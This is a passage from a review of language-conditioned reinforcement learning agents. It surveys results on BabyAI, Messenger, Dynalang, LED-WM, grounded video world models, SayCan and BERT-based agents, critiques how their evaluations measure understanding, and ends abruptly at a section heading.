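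Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) later removed an image-processing step that discarded detail. In *BabyAI 1.1*, they report that this alone cut the episodes needed for GoToLocal from about 1.3 million to 0.4 million. With two further changes, success on the hardest level after a million demonstrations rose from 77 to 90.4 per cent.

By 2026, language models had made much of BabyAI easy, at least in versions that describe the grid in text. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports a score of 96.67 for a language model trained with reinforcement learning, similar to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) used only one of the five BabyAI tasks in a popular test suite, because a simple prompted language model had already saturated the other four. Agents also learn faster. The agent in *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) passed 80 per cent on a text version of GoToLocal within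 25,000 time steps, while the 2018 agent needed more than 25,000 episodes, each made up of many steps.

These scores don't show that the original problem is solved. When the observation includes the words "red ball", an agent can match them to the instruction without connecting "red" to anything it sees. This can be even easier when the actions name objects too. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent on 18 levels and raised its average return from 0.79 to 0.82 by adding a language model's suggestions, but the agent could choose ready-made actions such as "go to red ball 1".

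Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison with 2018 in *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning*. On GoToSeq, where the agent has to visit objects in sequence, their method reached 63.9 per cent success after 1,000 demonstrations, and an earlier method reached 59.3 per cent. The 2018 agent reached 95.4 per cent after a million. Agents can therefore be trained with a thousandth of the demonstrations, but so far they fail about one mission in three, and the newer agent started with a pretrained representation of language.

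### Computing reward from a sentence

BabyAI can reward an agent for following any of its instructions because a programmer defined what each one means. Bahdanau and colleagues replace that definition with a learned classifier, D(u, s), which estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction u. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5. The classifier trains alongside the agent. Its positive examples are instructions paired with finished states, such as a picture of a red circle above a blue square, and its negative examples are the states the agent reaches.

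As the agent improves, more and more of the "negative" examples are really successes, and training on them would teach the judge to reject correct work. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the judge's score and discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Discarding the top 75 per cent worked best, and when they discarded less, performance eventually deteriorated.

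The judge also makes the opposite mistake and rewards states that don't satisfy the instruction. Early in training, these false positives made up 20 to 50 per cent of its rewards, depending on how much the researchers discarded. The method corrects them through its ordinary training. The agent seeks out states that earn reward, these enter the pool of negative examples, and the judge learns to reject them. The discarding rule could in principle shield a false positive from this correction, since a wrong state with a high score looks just like a success, but the judge's accuracy still peaked at 99.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that the early false positives helped, because they gave the agent rewards to learn from before it could fully satisfy the instructions.

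The agent reached 99.5 per cent success on a set of 990 possible instructions about spatial relations. It did much worse at building shapes, for which the researchers wrote no success test and instead judged 200 results by eye. It built the right shape in 92 per cent of episodes with four blocks but only 24 per cent of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

The judge also remained useful after the environment changed. When the researchers made red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions about them fell from 98 to 52 per cent. Further training with the same, unchanged judge raised it to 69.3 per cent. The judge's criteria for completing an instruction still applied, but the agent had to find a new way to meet them.

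A sentence can also provide reward before the task is finished. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Crowd workers, rather than a program, wrote instructions for short clips of play, and a network learned to judge whether a sentence matched a record of actions. If φ is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, the extra reward at step t is

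γφₜ − φₜ₋₁

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a rise in the potential φ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.295 to the agent's reward, and a fall back to 0.2 subtracts 0.302. The agent therefore can't gain reward by going back and forth, and the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Across 15 tasks, agents with this reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one. But the network's only information about the agent's behavior was how often it had taken each action, so given "Jump over the skull", it rewarded jumping regardless of where the skull was. Learning a task faster with one sentence also didn't prepare the agent to respond to a different one.

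### A scripted teacher who comments

In all these experiments, the speaker says nothing more once the agent starts to move. *Yes, this Way!* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2023) tests a program, the teacher, that keeps commenting as the agent moves. The agent, or follower, moves a gripper over a board of puzzle pieces and can see only the area around it. The teacher first describes the target, then says "Yes this way" or "Not this direction" after the gripper has moved more than three squares. If the gripper lingers, the teacher repeats the description. The comments carry no reward, so the follower has to learn from the final result that they are useful.

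The teacher describes a piece by listing its properties in a fixed order, stopping once the description fits no other piece. When the description began with position, the follower picked the right piece in 71 to 73 per cent of test tasks without comments and about 94 per cent with them. When it began with shape, then colour, the follower succeeded in 13 per cent of tasks without comments and 71 per cent with them.

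Comments therefore helped most where the description gave the least guidance about where to go. Learning from task reward to use a correction such as "Not this direction" is a real advance on obeying one instruction. But much of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The teacher's comments are based on the target's location, so a follower could use them like "warmer" and "colder" in a children's game and make little use of the description. Training a follower with the comments but no description would show how much of the gain this strategy can produce.

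### Removing, swapping and recombining words

Removing the words shows whether an agent needs them, but it may need them only as distinct labels, as the text-adventure agent of Yao and colleagues did. Jiang and colleagues used a more informative test, swapping one instruction for another in the same scene.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a swap test for robot models that keeps both the scene and the random seed the same. The test records whether the gripper touches the named object and, separately, whether it lifts the object, so that a clumsy grasp doesn't count as a misunderstood word.

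An agent could pass a swap test by memorising each whole sentence. The recombination test rules this out by withholding some combinations of familiar words from training and testing the agent on them afterwards. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) withholds "red box" and "green ball" on several BabyAI levels. If the other object in the room has a familiar description, the agent can find the new one by elimination. Hermann and colleagues prevented this by drawing both objects from the withheld combinations, and their agent still chose correctly.

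Other agents lost some accuracy on new combinations:

| Agent | Familiar combinations (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chaplot and colleagues, objects in a row | 100 | 81 |
| Chaplot and colleagues, random positions | 83 | 73 |
| Sadler and colleagues, description only | 73 | 63 |
| Sadler and colleagues, with comments | 94 | 94 |

The teacher's comments could explain the apparently perfect recombination in the last row, since they could have led the gripper to the piece even if the follower didn't understand its description. A recombination test is convincing only if the agent can get the answer only from the words being tested.

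### Scripted speakers and absent partners

Even an agent that passes all three tests has learned only the meanings that a program assigns to words. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner counts as "above" one in the bottom left. They chose, by their own account arbitrarily, to count only the square immediately above. Their agent learned that rule almost perfectly, and would apply it even when a person used "above" more loosely.

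In BabyAI, an agent told to "go to a red door" succeeds by reaching any red door, but a person who says this may have a particular one in mind. The grammar also cannot express corrections such as "no, the other one" or reports such as "I've done the plates", so even a perfect score would leave an agent's handling of them untested. People's wording varies in many ways beyond the grammar's combinations of a few dozen words.

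These experiments also do not measure anything about a partner, such as how often a person would have to repeat an instruction or whether they would notice a mistake in time. The teacher in *Yes, this Way!* comes closest to a human partner, because its comments depend on what the follower does. Sadler and colleagues based it on a strategy that had already worked with human followers, which is evidence that people can follow such a teacher. This does not show whether the trained follower could work with a human teacher, and the follower has no way to signal that it is lost.

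## Experiments with world models that read language

Language-conditioned policies learn what words mean from which actions earn reward, which suits instructions better than facts and reports. Some researchers have therefore trained agents to treat words as evidence about the future. In this approach, an agent understands "the bottle is in the living room" to the extent that the sentence improves its predictions of what it will see there. It then uses those predictions to choose its actions.

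### Words as evidence

Suppose a bottle is equally likely to be in any of a home's three rooms. A robot that has heard nothing can give the living room a probability of only 1/3. If it then finds the bottle there, its surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it has heard and understood "the bottle is in the living room", its surprise is close to zero. Learning what the sentence means therefore helps a world model trained to reduce surprise whenever the robot passes through the living room, even if the robot's job that day is to find some papers. For an agent that learns from reward alone, it helps only when the job involves the bottle.

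Lin and colleagues argue that most of what people say to a robot can serve as evidence in this way. A description helps the robot predict what it will observe. A general fact, such as what a wrench is for, helps it predict what its actions will do, and an instruction helps it predict which outcomes will earn reward.

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a world model that reads language can reduce the effort people have to put in. Suppose a robot has learned a separate policy for each of twenty jobs, and the floor becomes slippery. Without a world model, it needs new experience of all twenty jobs. If the policies share a world model, a person can tell the robot about the floor once, and it can revise every policy by practising in simulation. This only works if the world model can turn a new sentence into correct predictions.

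### From a word and an image to a plan

Lin and colleagues built an agent called Dynalang on top of DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a world model and trains an agent inside it. Dynalang receives one image and one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at every time step, so it can process language while it acts. The token is blank when nobody is speaking. Many earlier agents received a whole instruction before they started to act.

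At step t, an encoder compresses the image xₜ and the token lₜ into a short code zₜ, with the help of a memory hₜ of earlier steps. The agent chooses an action aₜ from the code and the memory. A second network then updates the memory and predicts the next code before the next image and token arrive:

zₜ ~ enc(xₜ, lₜ, hₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁ = seq(zₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

When they do arrive, the encoder produces the actual code zₜ₊₁, and training reduces the gap between the two. The prediction loss is

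L_pred = 0.5 · max(1, KL[zₜ ‖ ẑₜ])

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution over codes is from the actual one. The maximum makes training ignore gaps that are already small. This loss changes only the prediction. A similar term, with a weight of 0.1, changes the code itself to make it easier to predict.

With these two losses alone, the model could learn a useless code that never changes, because such a code is perfectly predictable. Dynalang therefore also trains a decoder that uses the code and the memory to recover the image, the token, the reward and whether the episode continues. Training penalises errors in each of the four, so the code has to keep information about what the agent saw and heard.

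The policy learns entirely from imagined experience. Starting from a code that the agent reached in real play, the policy picks an action and the world model predicts the next code and reward. They repeat this for 15 steps. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher imagined returns than expected. Task reward still determines what the policy learns to do, but the policy receives language through a code and a memory learned through prediction.

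Suppose an untrained agent receives the words "the bottle is in the living room" one by one while it wanders through the kitchen. At first the words have no effect on its predictions. But over many episodes, it repeatedly sees a bottle in the living room some time after receiving that sentence, and it predicts the scene badly whenever its memory has lost the words. Training therefore adjusts the network to retain them and to connect "bottle" with the bottle's appearance.

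In an example from a trained agent, the model predicted that the bottle would come into view in the last corner of the living room at steps 61 to 65. The agent had heard "get the bottle", and the model also predicted a reward for picking it up. The model could predict words from what the agent had seen, too. The agent had seen plates on the kitchen counter at step 30, and when it later heard "the plates are in the", the model's most likely next word was "kitchen".

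The model can also imagine different futures that are consistent with what the agent has heard. In another example, the agent had heard that the papers and the bottle were in the living room, and its task involved the papers. In one imagined future, the papers were on the table, and the model predicted a reward for picking them up. In another, the bottle was on the table, and the model predicted no reward. These examples illustrate the mechanism, but they don't measure how often it works.

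### Dynalang's results

Most test environments contain no language except instructions, so Lin and colleagues built their own, HomeGrid. The agent moves through a grid with three rooms, sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, and has 100 steps to complete as many tasks as it can. There are 38 tasks, such as finding an object, moving it to another room or opening a bin.

A program gives the agent three kinds of hint. The first describes where things are, and includes reports such as "I moved the bottle to the kitchen", which BabyAI's grammar could not express. The second names the action that opens a particular bin. The correct action changes between episodes, and a wrong guess can disable the bin. The third is a correction, "no, turn around", which the program may give when the agent is moving away from its target. The agent could learn everything in the hints by exploring, so the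 task is language-assisted.

Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with two *model-free* agents, R2D2 and IMPALA, which learn a policy without a world model. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, either with instructions alone or with instructions and one kind of hint. Dynalang scored higher with every kind of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2 learned to use instructions and corrections, which are closely tied to reward, but its performance fell as the language it received became more diverse. IMPALA struggled to learn the tasks.

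Lin and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from two training runs per agent and from hints that follow fixed templates. Dynalang was also much larger than R2D2, with 281 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with 27 million. Lin and colleagues found that enlarging R2D2 did not help, but their largest version had only 37 million.

Lin and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the first stage of Messenger, a game in which the agent has to read a manual. They tested Dynalang against a version that kept its world model for images but fed the language straight to the policy. The full Dynalang performed substantially better. Since both versions had a world model, this suggests that the advantage came from modelling words and images together.

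Dynalang also learned to follow directions written by people. It trained in scans of real homes on 10,819 crowdsourced instructions, such as to leave the bedroom, go down the hallway and stop in the bathroom. It succeeded on significantly more of them than R2D2 but trailed the best specialised methods, many of which learn from expert demonstrations. It also received a reward for each movement towards the goal, which is more guidance than most people would provide.

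In LangRoom, the agent has to speak. A program asks "what color is the ball?", and the agent has to walk to the ball's corner, look at it and produce the right colour word at the right moment. It earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.1 for a wrong one. The agent learned to look before answering. When Lin and colleagues enlarged its vocabulary from 15 words to 10,000 by adding dummy words, it stopped learning because it had too many utterances to try. It recovered when they biased its choice towards words that the world model predicted would come next, which shows that a model that predicts speech can also narrow down what an agent might say.

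Because the world model learns separately from the policy, it can also train on text without images or actions. Lin and colleagues pretrained it on two million short stories generated by GPT-4, then trained the agent on Messenger's second stage. The agent scored higher than one that used word representations from T5, a pretrained language model, although the stories had nothing to do with the game. If this result holds at larger scale, an agent could learn much of its English before anyone has to talk to it.

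### Messenger and the attention between sentences and entities

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced Messenger, a game played on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent has to collect a message from one entity and deliver it to another without touching an enemy. It earns a reward of 0.5 for collecting the message and 1 for delivering it. Touching an enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, gives a reward of −1 and ends the game.

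Each entity appears on the grid as a symbol. The manual describes the entity's role, and from the second stage also its movement, in sentences such as "the plane fleeing from you has the classified report". Two games can look identical but assign different roles, so an agent can't win consistently without the manual. Crowd workers wrote the 5,316 descriptions by paraphrasing prompts, and used many names for the same thing, such as "jet", "airliner" and "flying machine". Some made typos, such as "plan" for "plane".

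Memorising which entity had which role in training also hurts an agent in the test games. An entity that is the goal in a test game was never the goal in training, and the same is true of the entity with the message. An agent that had learned "the ship is usually the goal" would therefore be wrong about the goal in every test game.

To use the manual, an agent has to work out which sentence describes which symbol. Hanjie and colleagues designed a network called EMMA to do this with *attention*, a calculation that lets one item draw information from others in proportion to how well they match. EMMA turns each entity's symbol e into a vector called a query, qₑ. It turns each sentence z into a key, k_z, which is compared with the query, and a value, v_z, which carries the sentence's content. In simplified form, the weight that entity e gives to sentence z is

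w(e, z) = exp(qₑ · k_z) / Σ exp(qₑ · k_z′)

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the manual. EMMA then represents the entity by the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the plane's query has a match of 3 with the sentence about the plane, 1 with the sentence about the ferry and 0 with the sentence about the researcher. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The plane's square on the grid now mostly contains the information "has the message and is fleeing". The policy can therefore use the same rule in every game, which is to go to whichever square has the message, and it needs the entities' names only to look up their roles.

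EMMA learns which symbol each word refers to, such as which one is the plane, from game rewards alone. Rewards can teach this because an agent that reads the wrong sentence will tend to run into enemies. Hanjie and colleagues also made some entities appear only in fixed groups during training, so that the agent could not match words to symbols just from which ones occurred together. EMMA's win rate on unseen games was more than 40 per cent higher than those of several other methods.

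On the hardest stage, though, EMMA won only about 10 per cent of games. Two mages may share the grid at that stage, and the agent has to tell the fleeing one from the chasing one by watching them move. With a network built for matching, reward alone taught EMMA the names of things, but it taught words for behaviour much less well. A world model ought to learn those words easily, since "fleeing" is a prediction about where something will go next.

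### Unseen games

Dynalang learned Messenger faster than EMMA and R2D2, and was the only agent tested that made real progress on the hardest stage. But Lin and colleagues measured this performance on the training games. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) retrained Dynalang with its published code and tested it on unseen games. They also tested their own agent, LED-WM, and collected results for two model-free methods, EMMA and CRL.

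| Method | World model | Stage 1 wins (%) | Stage 2 wins (%) | Stage 3 wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang, retrained | Yes | 3 (see below) | 4 (see below) | 3 (see below) |
| LED-WM | Yes | 100 | 51.6 | 35.0 |
| CRL | No | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| EMMA | No | 85 | 45 | 10 |
| EMMA, with a curriculum | No | 88 | 95 | 22 |

Nguyen and Lee report Dynalang's results as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 without a unit, in a table where the other rows are percentages. Dynalang won 3 to 4 per cent of games if these numbers are fractions, or roughly one game in 3,000 if they are percentages. Fractions seem more likely, because even an agent that moved aimlessly should win more than one game in 3,000, but either way Dynalang almost always lost.

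In stage 1, the three entities stand still, two steps from the agent, so an agent that walked to one at random would win about a third of the time. Dynalang's much lower win rate suggests that it had learned something systematic and wrong. It may have memorised which entities had the useful roles in training, a rule that the test games reverse. A fault in the retraining could also explain the result. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Nguyen and Lee did not start each stage from an agent trained on the previous one, but this difference can't explain a failure on the first stage.

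Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang fails because it has no explicit means of matching sentences to entities. LED-WM therefore adds attention like EMMA's to a DreamerV3 world model. It also gives each entity's query a record of how the entity has moved. At every step, it multiplies two arrows of length 1, one pointing from the agent to the entity and the other in the direction of the entity's movement:

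D = (direction from agent to entity) · (direction of entity's movement)

D is 1 when the entity flees directly from the agent, −1 when it heads straight for the agent, and 0 when it moves sideways. This lets a query match "the fleeing mage" to the right mage. Nguyen and Lee also removed the decoder that reconstructs observations, because they found it made the policy generalise worse. LED-WM still predicts codes, rewards and the ends of episodes. Its success suggests that an agent can learn from a manual without reconstructing all its observations, and that Dynalang's approach may need help matching descriptions to entities.

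LED-WM won every game on stage 1, and on stage 3 its win rate was similar to CRL's. On stage 2 it did clearly worse than CRL and EMMA with a curriculum. In every stage 2 training game, one entity chases the agent, one flees and one stays still. The test games use other mixtures, such as three chasers. On a version of the test that kept the training mixture, LED-WM won 96.6 per cent of games. It had apparently learned to rely on that mixture, which the manual did not mention.

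Nguyen and Lee think CRL coped better because it includes a mechanism against such misleading correlations. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023) describes how CRL first works out a concept for each entity from the text, for example that the mage is an enemy, and then passes these concepts to the policy. EMMA reached 95 per cent by practising on easier games first, and without that curriculum it won 45 per cent, slightly less than LED-WM. The method of matching words to entities and the order of training made at least as much difference as having a world model, so these results don't show that agents need one to understand new manuals.

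Zhang and colleagues built MESSENGER-WM, a variant of the game, to test whether a world model can handle new combinations of familiar facts. In NewCombo, three entities appear together for the first time, but each has a role and movement it had in training. In NewAttr, the group is familiar, but every entity has a new role, a new movement or both. NewAll combines the two difficulties.

Zhang and colleagues trained world models on 100,000 recorded games. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, simulated new games only marginally better than a model that ignored the manual. It did much better once they gave it a form of EMMA's attention, and the resulting model, EMMA-LWM, came close to one that received a perfect interpretation of every sentence. They then trained policies inside EMMA-LWM with the help of an expert player. Nguyen and Lee compared the scores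 with LED-WM's, where a perfect game earns 1.5:

| Method | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA-LWM, expert guides each action | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies near-optimal plans | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies weaker plans | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| LED-WM | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

LED-WM scored highest on all three tests, and on NewAll it scored nearly twice as high as the next-best method. It needed no expert, but it played the game for 10 million steps. That much practice is easy to run in a grid game but would be infeasible in someone's kitchen.

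Nguyen and Lee also tested an idea close to the slippery-floor argument by giving LED-WM the manual and opening position of an unseen game and letting its policy practise on imagined versions before playing. The average score rose from −0.11 to −0.01 on stage 3, and from 1.448 to 1.451 on the easier version of stage 2. A new description can therefore improve a policy without new experience, but so far the improvement is very small.

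### World models built on pretrained video models

Dynalang and LED-WM had to learn from their own experience what things look like and how they move. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large model that already connects video to language, originally built to find videos that match a piece of text. An encoder turns a video into a detailed code, and a second part, the readout, condenses that code into a list of numbers. The readout does the same for text, so that a video and an accurate description of it receive similar lists.

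Li and colleagues leave this model unchanged and train only a predictor. Given the current camera image and a possible movement of the robot's arm, the predictor estimates the code of the video that would follow. It receives the movement as a series of drawings of the arm in its future positions. It trains on recordings of robots, with no language. To follow an instruction, the robot considers several movements and carries out the one whose predicted future is most similar to the instruction:

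a* = argmaxₐ cos(readout(predicted future of a), readout(instruction, current image))

They tested this on WISER, a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Instructions refer to the cubes and pictures in ways that require general knowledge, for example about animals or landmarks. The 288 test tasks use new pictures and wording but the same 12 motions as the training tasks, so a robot that fails has usually chosen the wrong motion. The robot with the world model completed 87 per cent of the test tasks. Ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, were trained on the same demonstrations. They averaged 90 per cent on the training tasks but 22 per cent on the test tasks, where the best reached 47 per cent. They still picked things up and put them down smoothly, but they chose the wrong cube or destination, much like the robots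 that Jiang and colleagues tested with changed instructions.

Further tests show that prediction was essential. When Li and colleagues removed the predictor and scored its input directly, success fell to 9 per cent, about the same as choosing one of the 12 motions at random. When they replaced the predicted future with the real one, success was 93 per cent, so prediction errors lowered success by only 6 percentage points.

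The approach also worked outside WISER. In more realistic simulated scenes, a version trained on real and simulated robot data completed all 70 trials, compared with 66 for a planner using a leading commercial vision-language model. On a physical robot, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps, compared with 52 for the same planner. The instructions for these steps included indirect references, such as a container "in the sky color". Both systems need another program to propose workable movements.

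Li and colleagues achieve this by giving up part of Dynalang's purpose. In their system, language affects which future the robot prefers but doesn't change its predictions. This works for instructions, which describe an outcome the person wants. But the robot would also treat a statement such as "the bottle is in the living room" as a goal, and choose whichever movement seemed most likely to result in such a scene.

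In *Tiresias*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) test world models on a much wider range of activities. Their benchmark combines 15 datasets, with 142,987 episodes of robot navigation, robot arms, video games and driving. A language model wrote three instructions for each episode (one short, one detailed and one based on landmarks), for a total of 428,961, and people checked them against the videos.

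The agent, also called Tiresias, generates 128 possible paths from the instruction alone, without looking at the scene. A ranking program picks the eight that best fit the words. A video model then generates a video of what the agent would see along each path, and a second ranking program compares these videos with the instruction. The agent then combines both rankings to choose a path.

Tiresias scored 63 out of 100 on new episodes from sources it had trained on and 51 on episodes from sources it had not. The best earlier methods scored 54 and 42. The score is the average of the success rate and a measure of how closely the agent's whole path matches the recorded one. An episode counts as a success if the agent finishes within one average step of the recorded endpoint, and robot arms must also have the gripper in the right state. An agent that carried out the instruction in another acceptable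 way could therefore fail.

Imagination contributed less to the agent's success than the first ranking program did. On familiar sources, a path chosen at random from the 128 succeeded 13 per cent of the time, the path that the first program ranked highest succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and the full system reached 60 per cent. So the agent could succeed in more than half of the episodes without seeing anything, probably because the language model had data about the recorded path when it wrote the instructions, which therefore describe the shape of the movement. An agent can exploit this by connecting words to actions without connecting them to anything it perceives. This is the reverse of the problem with LIBERO, where robots could often ignore the words.

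### World models that a person can inspect

None of these experiments had a human partner, so nobody spoke to an agent while it acted, noticed its misunderstandings or tried to correct them. People did write the manuals for Messenger and the directions for Dynalang's navigation test. They also checked the instructions for Tiresias, and volunteers rated a sample of those instructions at an average of 5.37 out of 6.

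Of these experiments, the one by Zhang and colleagues came closest to working with people, though it used a simulated person. Their agent uses its world model to plan before it acts, then presents the plan for review. The reviewer can correct the world model, for instance by describing how an entity behaves, and the agent plans again. On NewAll, the hardest test, an agent that could use such descriptions earned three to four times the average reward of one whose world model learned only from observation.

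If people could see a plan before anything happens, they could catch a misunderstanding while it is still harmless. The simulation can't show whether real reviewers would succeed, since they would have to spot the faulty step, work out which misunderstanding caused it and describe the correction in words the model can interpret.

Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose making the world model itself the common ground between a person and a robot. They argue that a robot's reliability depends on what the people around it expect, so designers can't guarantee it in advance by verifying a network. In their proposal, the robot maintains an explicit model of the situation and of what the person intends, which both partners can consult and update as they work. The model has to be simple enough to update in real time but detailed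 enough to include gestures, gaze and context as well as words. This position paper reviews earlier work, including the group's own studies of how pointing and gaze help a robot identify what someone is referring to, but it reports no experiment on the proposal.

Dynalang's memory would not meet this standard. Lin and colleagues can decode it into images and words, but a person can't edit it. One alternative is a model that writes its predictions as text. People can read, edit and check these predictions, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models. The survey also covers models that predict both the human user and the environment. Such a model could represent that the person has gone to fetch the plates. The models in Dynalang, LED-WM and Tiresias don't need to do this, since their worlds contain no partner.

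Some older evidence supports making the model inspectable. People were less prone to false confidence in Chai and colleagues' robot when it described what it saw, but the robot revealed only what it perceived. A direct test of Kwok and colleagues' proposal would give two groups of people the same robot with the same world model, but let only one group see and edit the model. Experimenters would then compare how much work each human-robot pair finished and how quickly it recovered from misunderstandings.

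## Experiments that start from a pretrained language model

Dynalang did better at Messenger after training on unrelated stories, but other researchers rely on text much more heavily. They start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of writing and use reward or recordings of robots to connect its words to actions.

### What text can supply

"Sofa" and "couch" occur in similar sentences, so a model trained to predict missing words represents them by similar lists of numbers. Suppose an agent receives these numbers as input and learns from reward to go to the sofa when given the word "sofa". "Couch" produces nearly the same input, so the agent will probably go to the sofa for that word too, although it was never rewarded for doing so.

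On this view, the meanings of words should come from text, and reward only has to link them to what the agent sees and does. Teaching would take much less work, because a person could teach the agent each object once instead of every phrase for it. This also partly answers Harnad, since an all-Chinese dictionary can help someone who has already learned a few hundred Chinese words by looking at things. But some words that call for opposite actions, such as "left" and "right", occur in almost the same sentences, so an agent may still have to learn the difference between them by acting.

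### Four ways to connect a language model to actions

The most conservative design uses a *frozen* language model, whose weights never change, to convert the instruction into numbers that an ordinary policy takes as input. Reinforcement learning trains the rest of the agent, including the network that processes images and the layers that choose actions.

In GLAM, which Carta and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model is itself the policy. The agent plays a text version of BabyAI. At each step, the model receives a prompt with the goal, a description of what the agent can see and the available actions. The program computes how likely the model is to continue the prompt with the words for each action, then scales these likelihoods to add up to 1:

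π(a | prompt) = P(words of a | prompt) / Σ P(words of a′ | prompt)

If the language model assigns a likelihood of 0.06 to "go forward", 0.02 to "turn left" and almost zero to the other actions, the agent goes forward about three times in four. Online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own play, then adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely.

Google's SayCan (2022) leaves the language model unchanged and uses it to choose among skills that a robot has already learned. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up a cup", and a score:

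score = P(description | instruction) × P(success | current state)

The language model supplies the first factor, and a value function trained with reinforcement learning supplies the second, an estimate of the skill's chance of success. Suppose a person asks for something to drink from, and the cups are in a closed cupboard. The language model might give "pick up a cup" 0.6 and "open the cupboard" 0.3. If the value function estimates their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot opens the cupboard first.

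A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) maps camera images and words directly to motor commands. Designers start with a model pretrained on images and text, add a way to output movements, and usually train it to copy recorded demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T are examples, and Google's Gemini Robotics and its game-playing agent SIMA 2 also build on pretrained models of images and text. Unlike with a frozen model, robot training can overwrite what a VLA learned from text, such as the fact that a couch is a sofa.

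### Commands from templates and commands from people

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) ran the first clear test of whether agents trained on template instructions can follow instructions written by people. They trained agents on templates in a simulated room, then gave them commands that people had typed. Earlier work had instead swapped synonyms into template sentences.

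In the first task, the agent followed instructions such as "Find a pillow" by lifting the right one of two objects. The second task used instructions such as "Put a mug on the tray", in a room with three small objects, a bed and a tray. An agent that chose at random would succeed half the time in the first task and one time in six in the second.

To collect commands for the first task, the researchers asked 40 crowd workers to explore a room with a single object and type what they saw. For the second, workers saw one red object and one white one, and had to ask for the red one to be put on the white one without mentioning colours. The templates for the second task used 19 different words, and the workers used 180, in commands such as "Keep the cup in atub" and "place the rail on tthe bed".

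Some agents had a frozen copy of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. Others learned all their words from the templates. The researchers also trained some agents on text with typing errors, replacing 1 per cent of characters with ones from neighbouring keys.

| Agent | Find, templates (%) | Find, people (%) | Put, templates (%) | Put, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
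| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| No pretraining, whole words | 91 | 61 | 99 | 36 |
| No pretraining, word pieces, typing errors | 86 | 69 | 97 | 56 |
| BERT, word representations averaged | 93 | 76 | 99 | 49 |
| BERT, trained attention layer, typing errors | 89 | 73 | 98 | 70 |
| People | – | 75 | – | 69 |

The second row shows that an agent's score on template commands is a poor guide to how well it follows people's commands. One agent carried out 99 per cent of template commands but only 36 per cent of people's. Much of this gap came from spelling. An agent with no pretraining that split words into pieces and practised with typing errors reached 56 per cent, more than the simplest agent with BERT. Between the two agents that trained with typing errors, BERT added 14 percentage points on the second task and only 4 on the first.

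BERT helped far more with new vocabulary. When synonyms replaced both nouns in a "put" command, the agent without pretraining succeeded 13 per cent of the time and the best agent with BERT succeeded 70 per cent of the time. An agent that used BERT's representations of separate words, without its ability to interpret each word in context, reached 36 per cent, so knowledge of synonyms alone does not explain the full gain.

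With pretraining, the researchers didn't have to collect human commands for all of the training episodes, but the agents still needed about 7 million episodes to learn the first task and 30 million to learn the second.

The best agents performed about as well as five people who tried to carry out the same kind of command. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents were close to the best possible score, since some commands were hopelessly ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when several objects could be toys. But the experiment created some of that ambiguity, because the person who wrote "a toy" had seen only one small object, while the agent faced three. Someone who could see all three would probably have been more specific, and a listener who could speak could have asked which toy. The human score is therefore a limit only for carrying out a stranger's written commands, and two partners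 who could talk might do much better.

Later robot benchmarks have often used language models to vary the wording of instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds irrelevant chat to an instruction, describes an object indirectly or changes how much reasoning the instruction requires. These changes cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an early VLA, from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 91.2 per cent on the reworded instructions.

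A language model's rewordings don't include the errors of someone who types badly or mistakes a train for a tractor, so the high scores may overstate the progress since 2020. The scores could also be high because the robots ignore their instructions, in which case rewording the instructions would make no difference.

### Robots that don't need the instruction

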